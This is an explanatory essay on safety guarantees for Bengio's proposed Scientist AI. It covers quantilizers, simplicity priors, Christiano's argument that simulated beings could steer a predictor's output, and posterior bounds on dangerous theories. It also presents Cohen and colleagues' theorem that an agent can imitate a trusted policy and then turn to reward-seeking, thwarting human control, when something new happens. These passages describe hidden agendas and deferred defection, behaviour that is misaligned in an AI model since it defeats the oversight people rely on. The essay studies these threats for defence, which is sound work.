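Real systems, such as the 2026 Predictor with its Explainer, may fall between these two cases, because nobody can average over every possible theory. The table compares the three methods for a theory with a weight of 0.001. The middle row is for a system that draws ten theories in proportion to their weights, whereas the Explainer would search for relevant statements.

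| Method | How often the theory affects a decision | Largest change to the probability when it does |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | Every time | 0.001 |
| Average over ten sampled theories | About 1 time in 100 | 0.1 if drawn once |
| Follow one sampled theory | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 |

The average change over many decisions is the same in all three cases. But a decision often depends on whether a probability is above some threshold, and a change of 0.001 crosses a threshold much less often than a change of 0.1 or 1.

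Averaging risk estimates across theories is especially good at preventing a few low-weight theories from obscuring a risk. If a theory with a weight of 0.001 predicts zero risk and the others predict 1%, the average is still 0.999%. Theories that predict zero risk would need more than 90% of the total weight to bring the average below 0.1%. Averaging also preserves warnings from low-weight theories. If only the theory with a weight of 0.001 predicts a disaster, and predicts it with certainty, the average risk is 0.1%, which would trigger a filter set at 0.05%. A sample of ten theories drawn by weight would omit that theory about 99% of the time.

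This protection depends on the theory's weight after the system takes the question into account. An assumption in the question changes the weights as data would. Suppose a user asks what would happen if some event occurred, and that event is certain under the bad theory but has a one in 10,000 chance under the others. The bad theory's weight then rises from 0.1% to about 91%, and the average mostly reflects its predictions. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting questions whose assumptions have a probability of effectively zero, but that check alone wouldn't catch an assumption with a one in 10,000 chance.

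### A similar bound for predictors

Averaging also helps only if the trained network closely approximates the average. Training starts from random settings, so its result is a kind of random draw. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proved a bound on this draw that closely resembles Taylor's.

They group possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the harm filter would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's dangerous fraction. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R.

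R corresponds to the catastrophic share and C to the reweighting factor. Bengio and colleagues call the starting distribution a base distribution, but it is a distribution over Predictors, not theories. No published work seems to apply Taylor's requirement to the Scientist AI by name. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* comes close, but it is about generative models in general. The 2026 paper does not cite Taylor's paper, though it does cite *Embedded Agency*, which discusses quantilizers.

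The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. (ELK, eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The 2026 paper gives the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

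Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption. If one mistaken belief about which replies are harmful caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction could be as high as 1%.

Even a very small R would leave open most of the ways theories can do harm. The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. It also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. If a malign hypothesis had enough posterior weight to hide a risk, a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would hide it too, and the theorem would not count that Predictor as dangerous.

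## How much prior probability dangerous theories receive

A malign hypothesis can hide a risk only if it has enough posterior weight, which depends partly on its prior weight. The simplicity prior has no term for harm, so a theory that would mislead its users gets the same prior weight as a harmless theory of the same length. The total prior probability of dangerous theories therefore depends on how many there are at each length.

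### One theory and a class of theories

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the total prior weight of all dangerous theories, because it can draw any of them. A 30-bit theory has a weight of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. If 1,024 theories of that length are dangerous, their total weight is 2⁻²⁰, the same as that of a single 20-bit theory.

Theories of the same length have the same weight, so dangerous theories' share of the weight at any length is the fraction of theories of that length that are dangerous. If one theory in 50 were dangerous at every length, dangerous theories would hold 2% of the prior, however quickly weight fell with length. Favouring short theories reduces this share only if the fraction that is dangerous is lower among short theories than among long ones.

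The weights of all the theories can add up to at most 1. If every string of bits were a theory, the two one-bit strings would have a total weight of 1, the four two-bit strings would add another 1, and the sum would grow without end. To prevent this, the language has to make clear where each theory stops, so that no complete theory is also the beginning of another. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1.

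By the Kraft inequality, the weights 2⁻ᴸ in any such language add up to at most 1. If you toss a coin until the results spell out a complete theory, a particular theory of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ. No sequence of tosses can begin with two different complete theories, so these probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

The inequality limits the total prior probability of all theories, but not how much of that total goes to dangerous ones. In the four-theory example, if the theory with the code 0 is dangerous, then dangerous theories receive at least half of the prior probability.

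Long theories can also matter as a group. Suppose a language encodes each theory as its length followed by its content, and all the theories with n bits of content have a total weight of 1/(n(n + 1)). These totals add up to 1, and encoding the length of a theory with 1,000 bits of content takes about 20 more bits. Any single theory with more than 1,000 bits of content has a weight below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but together these theories have a weight of 1/1,001. If dangerous theories made up 1% of that weight, their share of the prior would be about one in 100,000. That is 100 times the maximum share for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 if the risk over 1,000 draws has to stay below 1%.

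A language can penalize length more heavily. If every bit of content comes with a second bit that shows whether the theory continues, the total prior probability of theories with more than 1,000 bits of content falls to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But a true theory with 1,000 bits of content then has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ instead of about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, so it needs far more evidence to become probable.

### The ten-bit argument

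Bengio and colleagues (2025) considered whether the posterior might include theories that explain the data but also encode hidden goals. They thought this would be difficult but called for more research. Their world model consists of many causal mechanisms that each link a few variables, and building an agent into them would take extra bits. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would divide a theory's prior weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and they expected elaborate agentic behaviour to need many more than ten.

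Adding ten specific bits to a theory divides its prior probability by 1,024. But there are 1,024 possible ten-bit additions, so the extended theories can together have as much prior probability as the original. (A language can allow all of them if one bit of every theory shows whether an addition follows.) If 1 in 64 of the additions is harmful, the 16 harmful versions together have 16/1,024, or 1/64, of the original's probability. This total is the same for longer additions if the same fraction is harmful. With 20 bits, each version has about a millionth of the original's probability, but there are about a million versions.

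The fraction of additions that are harmful therefore matters more than their length. If a harmful addition needs k of its bits to be exactly right and the others can be anything, then 1 in 2ᵏ additions is harmful. Six such bits give a fraction of 1 in 64, and a fraction below 1 in 10 million requires at least 24 bits.

Twenty-four bits is three characters of ordinary computer text, and a planner that can pursue a hidden goal while predicting the data well would presumably need many more. So Bengio and colleagues may be right about agents whose goals a theory has to spell out. But a hidden agenda can take many forms, and each adds to the total prior probability of dangerous theories. If about a million different agendas would be dangerous, the number of fixed bits has to rise from 24 to 44 to keep the class as rare. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* accounts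 for this by weighting a hypothesis by its total chance of being sampled, rather than only by its shortest encoding.

The ten-bit argument is weaker for dangerous theories that contain no agent. In English, adding three letters and a space turns "toxic" into "not toxic". A theory with this error may be as short as the true one, and if the substance is new, it may fit every past observation.

### The cost of extra computation

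Bengio and colleagues gave a second reason, based on limited computing power. The system would use the inference machine to estimate each theory's likelihood. If a theory's consequences take a lot of computation to work out, the estimate is likely to be too low, and the theory receives less weight.

Applying the equations of quantum physics directly to large molecules takes too much computation, so the system would put more trust in the approximations of chemistry for molecules and of biology for living things. Similarly, a theory in which an agent works out a long plan to take over would use computation that could have made its predictions more accurate. Bengio and colleagues conclude that an agentic theory would suffer a "double penalty", because it would be longer and predict less well.

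This is a good reason to expect little weight on theories whose agents plan all the time. It is less useful when the harmful part of a theory takes little computation. For example, a theory that treats every leak from a certain factory as harmless may take less computation to apply than the true theory, because it skips the chemistry of the leak.

The same penalty can reduce the weight of theories that correctly predict harm. For example, predicting that a hacker will find a way around a security system may take a long search. A theory that includes the search could lose weight to one that ignores the hacker and needs less computation, and a harm filter would then underestimate the risk.

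### Reasoners inside short programs

The ten-bit argument rests on the idea that a theory has a hidden agenda only if some of its bits describe one. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* that an agenda can also develop while a short program runs. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, is a simplicity prior over all possible computer programs. It ignores how long a program takes to run, so a very short program can perform an enormous computation without losing any prior probability.

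Christiano's argument goes like this:

1. Some short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws. An example of such laws is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive.
2. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings with preferences may evolve in it and spread.
3. The program also needs a rule for reading its output from the universe, such as "report the state of this cell at regular intervals". This takes few extra bits.
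4. The beings may discover that their universe has a short description. They could then infer that their behaviour affects the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior.
5. Some of them may want influence over other universes. They work out which data people there are trying to predict, and arrange for the likely output cells to match those data. Their program keeps its weight because it predicts well.
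6. When an important decision comes up, they change the output to steer it.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation where the last step could happen. People want to know what someone would conclude after thinking for a year in a sealed room, so they ask a predictor based on the universal prior in advance and act on its answer. Beings who had predicted everything correctly up to that point could supply their own conclusion instead.

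Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument with rough numbers. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life and 2 for reading out the result. He rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

A single 128-bit program has a prior weight of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, which would be negligible if an honest program could be much shorter. But Xu estimates that by the time someone uses the prior for an important decision, the observations contain at least a megabyte of information. Any program that accounts for them, honest or not, has to be about that long, so an extra 128 bits adds little to its length.

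The simulated beings may even have an advantage, sometimes called the anthropic update. They only have to predict well where people use a version of the prior that favours the beings' own universe. Xu guesses that this happens in between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and that one decision in 1,000 is worth influencing. An honest program needs extra bits to single out such a case, but the beings can find it by reasoning, which adds nothing to their program's length. If these guesses are right, the beings save about 30 to 40 bits, which multiplies their program's weight by about a billion to a trillion.

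Christiano thought it plausible that, among programs that do something interesting, dangerous ones hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight. This estimate is too rough to show whether the prior is safe for a quantilizer that can tolerate a catastrophic share of one in 10 million, since a billionth would be acceptable but a millionth would be too much.

### Objections to Christiano's argument

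One objection, a version of the ten-bit argument, is that a program that predicts honestly and then turns malign seems to need more bits than one that stays honest. Xu replies that the program needs no extra bits to specify the change, because the beings choose the strategy themselves as a consequence of laws already in the program.

Another objection is that the beings can't control the output because nothing inside their universe reveals which cells the program reads. Xu reports Christiano's answer that honest programs have a similar difficulty, since a rule that picks out one camera on Earth is also awkward to specify. The beings could also write to many likely places at once, though it is unclear how many of the possible output rules they could control. They would also need a lot of computing power to simulate the people they want to influence, and might prefer to use it for something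 else.

Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) compares how many bits an honest theory and a malign theory each need. The honest theory has to specify where in our universe the predictor is, because under the universal prior the data could as well come from the inside of a star as from a computer on an inhabited planet. The malign theory has to specify the laws of another universe, but much of the predictor's location takes no extra bits, because that universe's inhabitants would only target decision-makers. The argument therefore depends largely on whether the other universe's laws take more bits to specify than the predictor's location.

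If the malign theory is 24 bits longer than the honest one, it has about one 17-millionth of the honest theory's weight, which would meet the standard of one in 10 million, but if it is 24 bits shorter, it has about 17 million times the honest theory's weight. Xu's estimate for the simulated universe ranges from 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits), so nobody can estimate the difference nearly precisely enough to tell whether the malign theory meets the standard.

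Wyeth once rejected the argument that the universal prior is malign. He now finds no obvious flaw in its logic, but he lists many conditions that must hold for it to work. The other universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, because it can take many bits to specify a very late time. Its inhabitants must have ample computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rivals. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

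### Limits on computation

Simulating a universe takes an enormous amount of computation, so one remedy is to penalize running time as well as program length. The speed prior does this by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. Xu thinks this might reduce the weight of simulated civilizations, which need a long time to evolve and learn their own physics.

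However, the penalty is mild. A program that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps loses only about 332 bits, fewer than it takes to encode a short paragraph. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, that fast programs can be malign too. A fast program might work by searching for another program to do the task, and the program it finds might have its own goals.

A strict time limit would exclude the longest simulations. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed considering only programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed time, and noted that this still gives useful bounds on the total prediction error. Another commenter replied that such a limit would probably exclude our own universe, since simulating its physics exactly takes too long. The system would then have to use whatever fast program predicted well, and that program might have goals. The first commenter answered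 that most science outside particle physics already consists of approximations that take little compute.

A further difficulty is that no program can compute the universal prior exactly. Simulated beings would have to approximate it, and the civilizations they simulated would have to use even rougher approximations. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist, discusses this problem and questions whether the argument makes sense. One participant in the discussion thought it reasonable to assume that capable beings would find good approximations, and denied that good prediction always favours fast computations, since theories in physics can take a very long time to run.

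### Causal theories in natural language

Christiano's argument, in its original form, does not carry over well to the Scientist AI. It is about programs that can run for as long as they need, but the Scientist AI has limited computing power for working out what its causal theories imply. For example, a short theory could consist of the rules of the Game of Life and the claim that beings in some distant part of the grid produce the observed data. The inference machine couldn't work out what those beings would produce, so the theory would give the data almost no probability.

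A reviewer of Xu's post nevertheless thought that the details of the universal prior were unimportant, and that a similar problem could affect any system that:

- favours simple explanations;
- has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations and actions;
- can reason well enough to estimate which universes would contain simulations of it.

The Scientist AI meets the first condition. It may partly avoid the second, because theories in the 2026 design must explain events in the world rather than the system's input stream. As for the third, the reviewer considered it very dangerous to rely on a system being too weak for such reasoning, because that protection would disappear as the system improved.

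Natural language also makes it easy to state a malign hypothesis. "Everything happens as physics predicts until the people running this simulation intervene" has 12 words. At ten bits a word (an invented figure), adding it to a standard account of physics lengthens the description by about 120 bits, which lowers the prior probability by a factor of about 10³⁶. The ten-bit argument applies again because the theory now states the agenda. The sentence can also be phrased in many ways, which increases the total weight of the class. But it doesn't specify what the intervention will be, and a theory that steers a particular decision takes more bits to describe.

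Neural networks can add a bias towards some theories beyond that of the written prior. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network generalize in ways that people don't endorse, and he considers this an alignment problem. The Scientist AI would use neural networks both to generate theories and to judge them, so the weights it gives theories could differ from those the simplicity prior prescribes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that even the exact posterior can be mistaken if the prior is bad.

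### Choosing the description language

The choice of language can greatly change these weights. If one language has a 5-bit word for an agent that conceals its goals and another needs 40 bits to describe it, a theory that uses the concept once gets 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) times as much weight in the first language as in the second, relative to theories that don't use it. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether complexity is therefore subjective.

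If two languages can each express everything a computer can do, a theory's length in one differs from its length in the other by at most the length of a translation program. This is because putting the translation program in front of a theory written in one language makes it a theory in the other. But a 500-bit translation program still allows the theory's prior weights to differ by a factor of up to 2⁵⁰⁰. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that the different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. That convergence is little help with a rare disaster about which there are no data yet.

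Bengio's plan for the language would favour human knowledge. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he points out that a published theory can be described by its bibliographic reference. If there are 100 million works (again an invented figure), a reference takes about 27 bits, even if the theory would take 10,000 bits to write out in full. A completely new theory has no reference to use, though its description is shorter if it can build on existing concepts.

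This gives established science a much higher prior probability, and theories that use familiar concepts are easier for people to inspect. But the literature also contains theories of deception, accounts of successful frauds and novels about scheming machines. A reference to one of these takes no more bits than a reference to a chemistry paper, so a malign hypothesis that combined the two could be short.

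Designers might instead try to choose a language in which dangerous theories are long. Xu shows how this could fail by imagining python^10, a programming language in which every letter of a command has to appear ten times in a row. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and one command runs such text as ordinary Python. The shortest version of nearly every program therefore uses that command and puts the rest in quotation marks. If python^10 had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, these shortest versions would bypass them.

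The same could happen with a language for theories. If designers gave the concept of a concealed goal a 1,000-bit name, but a theory could define a new word for it in 60 bits, the effective penalty would be about 60 bits. Designers could prevent this by forbidding new definitions, but science needs them too.

Designers would also have to recognize dangerous theories by their wording, although most theories are harmful only in certain uses. Penalizing the wrong concepts could weaken the harm filter, as in the virus example. If the language added 20 bits to any statement that someone intends harm, offsetting the penalty would take evidence that favoured fraud by a million to one, and without it the filter would probably miss real frauds.

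One of Xu's suggestions, which doesn't require anyone to recognize dangerous theories, is to choose the version of the prior unpredictably, for instance by making it depend on very precise historical data. Simulated beings would then struggle to work out which version to target, and could lose the 20 to 30 bits that Xu guesses they gain by doing so. This works only if the history is hard to simulate and the beings in different universes can't coordinate. It wouldn't help with ordinary false theories that happen to be short.

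## What evidence removes and what it leaves

A dangerous theory that starts with almost no weight can end up with a substantial share of the posterior. The prior spreads its weight over every theory that anyone could write down, and most of these are nonsense. Evidence removes the nonsense, and the surviving theories share all the probability. We therefore need to compare the prior weight of the dangerous theories with that of the true theory, because we can learn very little from their weight alone.

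### A limit on the dangerous share

Bayesian updating reweights the prior, with the likelihood as the score. Write P(D) for the total prior weight of the dangerous theories, P(T) for the prior weight of the true theory, and ℓ for the likelihood of the true theory. Suppose for now that no dangerous theory fits the data better than the true one. Then:

- the dangerous theories have a total of at most P(D) × ℓ after the data;
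- the true theory has exactly P(T) × ℓ;
- all theories together have at least P(T) × ℓ, because the true theory is one of them.

The dangerous share of the posterior is the first quantity divided by the last. The likelihood cancels, which leaves:

dangerous share of the posterior ≤ P(D) / P(T)

Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits and the dangerous theories have a total prior weight of 2⁻¹¹⁰, or about 7.7 × 10⁻³⁴. This would be an excellent guarantee for a quantilizer that drew from the prior. But the true theory's prior weight is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound on the dangerous theories' posterior share is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Their share is about that large if they fit the data as well as the true theory does and the data rule out every other theory.

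The data can therefore multiply a theory's weight by up to 2¹⁰⁰, as much as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ could. Raising a 100-bit theory from its prior weight to near certainty requires a factor that large. Any other theory that fits the data equally well gains by the same factor.

The table shows how the limit depends on the gap between the two prior weights. The last column gives the bound on the risk per draw for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that draws from the posterior.

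| Prior weight of the dangerous theories | Largest share of the posterior | Bound on the risk per draw |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the true theory's | 50% | 100% |
| 10 bits lower | About 1 in 1,000 | About 10% |
| 20 bits lower | About 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 bits lower | About 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10 million |

(The first row counts the dangerous theories in the total too, which only makes a difference when the two weights are close.)

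The earlier standard of one in 10 million, which keeps the risk over 1,000 draws to 1%, requires a gap of just over 23 bits. A dangerous class with a prior weight of 2⁻¹¹⁰ fails this standard if the true theory takes 100 bits, and passes it easily if the true theory takes 80.

A theory that accounts for a large body of real data would be far longer than 100 bits. Both prior weights would then be extremely small, but their ratio would still determine how much of the posterior the dangerous theories could hold. That ratio also depends on the description language. If another language left the true theory at 100 bits but raised the prior weight of the dangerous class to 2⁻⁹⁵, the dangerous theories could hold up to 97% of the posterior.

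The language may not be able to express the true theory. The same calculation works with any harmless theory in its place, as long as no dangerous theory fits the data better than the harmless one.

### When a dangerous theory fits better than the truth

The true theory doesn't always fit the evidence best. Suppose a chemical process has a 0.1% chance of exploding each time it runs, but a dangerous theory implies that it can't explode. The probability of 1,000 runs without an explosion is 1 under the dangerous theory and 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, under the true one. Observing those runs therefore raises the odds of the dangerous theory relative to the true one by a factor of 2.7.

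This kind of luck is limited. A record of 1,000 quiet runs has a 37% chance of occurring, and in the other 63% of cases an explosion refutes the dangerous theory, so the average factor is 0.37 × 2.7 + 0.63 × 0, or 1. For any rival theory, the ratio of its likelihood to the true theory's, averaged over all the data the true theory could produce, is at most 1, because the rival's probabilities for those data can't add up to more than 1.

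*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to prove that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose much weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. The paper compares the inverse of the posterior weight to the price of a stock that makes no money on average. If such a stock had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting price, people could profit on average by buying it and selling if it reached that price. The result holds even if the observations aren't independent, but the true theory must have some prior weight.

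The same argument applies to the dangerous theories as a class. With probability at least 1 − δ, their posterior share never exceeds P(D)/(δP(T)), however much data arrives. In the 100-bit example, we can be 99% confident that the share stays below 100/1,024, or about 10%. Guarding against luck at this level adds 7 bits to the gap needed for the standard of one in 10 million, raising it from about 23 bits to about 30.

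### What the data can and cannot separate

Evidence removes a theory when the theory's predictions turn out wrong. Sometimes a single observation is enough, as when the process explodes and the theory had predicted it would not. More often a theory is only somewhat wrong about how likely things are, and it loses weight gradually, at a rate set by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true theory's probabilities and its own. This divergence is the average evidence each observation gives for the true theory over the rival.

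Suppose that 1% of leaks from a factory make someone ill, and a dangerous theory puts the figure at 0.1%. Each leak then lowers the dangerous theory's log weight relative to the true theory by about 0.02 bits on average, which is the KL divergence between their predictions. Evidence can therefore remove this theory, but slowly, since it takes about 1,200 leaks to reach 24 bits, which divides the theory's relative weight by about 17 million. If the dangerous theory is wrong only about a kind of leak that has never happened, ordinary leaks don't lower its relative weight at all, however many there are.

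The grue problem in philosophy is a similar case. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compares the hypothesis that all emeralds are green with the hypothesis that emeralds found until 2020 are green and later ones are blue. Before 2020, the evidence supported both equally well. Finding a green emerald after that refutes the second hypothesis, but not a version that puts the change in 2120. If stating the exception takes 15 extra bits, the 2120 version has 1/32,768 of the weight of the all-green hypothesis, and it will keep that fraction until 2120.

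Evidence from a faulty instrument can favour the wrong theory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider two theories about a variable meant to register harm. Under the true theory the variable marks harm that has occurred, and under its rival it marks harm that someone has recorded. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the same data and the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If the records ever fail, the data match the rival's predictions, so we should expect the true theory to lose weight just when the difference matters. Bengio and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect the true theory to prevail on its own, even if the records contain no mistakes.

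This is compatible with the well-known result, restated in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), that a universal prior's predictions become accurate after enough observations from any computable process. These predictions average over all theories, and they become accurate because the true theory has some weight in the average. If that weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the average gives any run of data at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the true theory gives it, so its total log loss exceeds the true theory's by at most 100 bits, however long the run.

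But a loss of 100 bits still allows some terrible forecasts. If the average gives a probability of 0.1% to a disaster that is certain under the true theory, it loses only about 10 bits, so the guarantee would allow ten such forecasts. If the true theory takes a million bits, the guarantee would allow 100,000 of them.

More computing power doesn't remove these theories either. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that more computing power makes the Scientist AI safer and more accurate, because training brings the network closer to the one correct answer, the posterior. But the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. In their 2026 paper, they state that a finite dataset may not contain enough information for the posterior to assess the relevant hazards correctly, and that this question is "not settled by our theorems". Their argument that a perfectly trained Predictor is safe assumes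 what they call guardrail adequacy, which means that the exact posterior, used behind the harm filter, keeps the risk of harm below the chosen threshold. A dangerous theory that fits all past data could make that assumption false.

### Imitating a trusted person

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that a Bayesian learner with a simplicity prior always leaves some probability on dangerous behaviour in new situations. The paper is about reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers train a system by rewarding it for results. The system follows a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. If the reward is faulty, a policy that earns nearly all of it may be disastrous, so developers commonly limit how far the policy can move from a trusted base policy.

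Developers usually measure the distance with the KL divergence, here between the proposed policy π and the base policy β:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a))

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the base policy has a probability of e⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 22,000) of doing something, a policy that always does it has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base policy.

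Cohen and colleagues describe quantilization as a closely related approach. A quantilizer can multiply any probability by at most 1/q, so its KL divergence from the base is at most ln(1/q), which is 10 nats when q is one in 22,000. A limit on KL divergence alone gives a weaker worst-case guarantee because it restricts only an average. If the base policy causes a catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion, the quantilizer could raise this to at most 0.002%, but another policy within 10 nats of the base could raise it to 50%.

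Many developers subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward instead of setting a fixed limit. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this penalty gives each option a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(R/b), where R is the reward and b is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as prior times likelihood. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and b is 0.1, the reweighting factor is at most e¹⁰. But if an agent can collect 100 such rewards in a row, the limit rises to e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too high to offer any protection.

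Cohen and colleagues raise another difficulty, which arises whatever the size of the limit. Nobody can write down exactly what a trusted person would do, so the base policy has to be a model that predicts that person. Training penalizes the model much more for giving too little probability to what the person does than for giving a little probability to things the person would never do.

Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, and a model that imitates the operator well gives a press a probability of 1%. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite divergence from the operator, because the operator's probability is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove in general that two policies can both be close to the same base policy while one is infinitely far from the other.

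Limiting total variation distance can be worse than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance measures how much probability must be moved between actions to turn one policy into another. A 10% limit would let an agent give a 10% chance to an action that the base policy never takes, whereas a limit on KL divergence would keep that action's probability at zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximizes reward under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximize the faulty reward gain probability, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

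### Copying a model until something new happens

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, ξ, that uses a simplicity prior over all computable models of the trusted person. Given a history of that person's actions, ξ predicts the next one by averaging over the models. Let U be the utility function an agent is supposed to maximize, such as the sum of its rewards. Let E be an event that happens now for the first time, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x.

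Theorem 1 then holds for any target value v below the best expected utility that the agent could achieve. There is a policy π that exceeds v, judged by ξ's own predictions of the environment, and whose KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, satisfies:

KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

The constant d is the code for a search through possible actions, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The last term is the length of a single number, the target value times the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, which the search uses as its stopping point. (The theorem as printed divides the sum by log 2, which gives a looser limit with natural logarithms. The proof supports the limit shown here.)

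The proof constructs the dangerous models explicitly:

1. Take any model of the trusted person.
2. Make a copy that behaves exactly like this model until E happens, and from then on follows a policy that seeks reward.
3. The copy is longer than the original by at most the number of bits on the right-hand side above. Call this number Δ. The copy therefore has at least 2⁻ᐃ times the original's prior weight.
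4. Until E happens, the copy and the original make the same predictions, so the data can't change the ratio between them.
5. Every model has such a copy. The originals' weights add up to 1, so the copies have a total posterior weight of at least 2⁻ᐃ.

When E happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2⁻ᐃ to the trusted person suddenly becoming a reward-seeker. An agent that does become a reward-seeker then has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator. This bound doesn't depend on the amount or content of the training data, so the theorem holds even if the trusted people would never behave this way.

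Suppose Δ is 40 bits (an invented figure). The copies then have a weight of at least about one in a trillion, and the agent's penalty for switching to reward-seeking is at most 40 bits, or about 28 nats. The agent incurs no penalty while it imitates the base policy, so it can wait to switch until something simple and unprecedented happens.

To show that the result would be a catastrophe, Cohen and colleagues add two assumptions to the theorem, which they consider fairly plausible. The first is that an agent in the real world can secure nearly maximal reward only by unsafe means, such as thwarting human control and setting its own reward to the maximum. The second is that the agent is clever enough to recognize this. Under those assumptions, a limit on KL divergence has to be tighter than Δ to prevent a catastrophe. K(U) adds little to Δ because the sum of rewards has a very short description.

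### Why more data helps so slowly

In Theorem 1, more training data changes only K(E). A longer history contains more events, so the simplest event that is still new takes more bits to describe. More data should also make the imitator a better model of the trusted person, but the theorem doesn't show that this improvement lets developers relax the limit.

Cohen and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually falls behind the logarithm of the number of time steps, and even the logarithm of that logarithm.

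The proof uses simple events of the form "the number of time steps reaches T". Most large numbers take many bits to specify, but some enormous ones take few. After a million steps, the history has not yet reached a billion or a trillion. If a language describes the step 10ⁿ with about log₂(n) bits plus a constant, going from 10⁶ steps to 10¹² raises the complexity of the next such milestone by about one bit. A million times as much data therefore only halves the weight of the copies. More compact notation, such as towers of powers, can describe far larger numbers with very few extra bits, which is why no computable function grows slowly enough to stay below the true growth of this complexity forever.

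An imitator is unlikely to expect anyone to change their behaviour at step one trillion. Each copy that predicts such a change has very little weight, but the proof requires only that this weight isn't zero and that data don't reduce it. Cohen and colleagues offer self-driving cars as a practical analogue, since unprecedented road conditions keep turning up even though developers have enormous datasets. They also suggest comparing the simplest new event in the past month of your life with the simplest one in your second month. The recent event is probably harder to describe, but the difference is small relative to how much you saw in between.

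### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that newer models have since overtaken. In a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student, an RL agent wrote the teacher's lines. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. After each student reply, DistilBERT, a small language model, rated how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received this rating as a reward between 0 and 1. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

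At first they subtracted a fixed penalty for KL divergence at each token, as developers commonly do, but they couldn't find a setting that worked. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore gave each agent a KL budget for the whole conversation and built the limit into its network so that the agent couldn't exceed it. The budget rose gradually over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps. They ran three experiments with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to get much less reward than the others.

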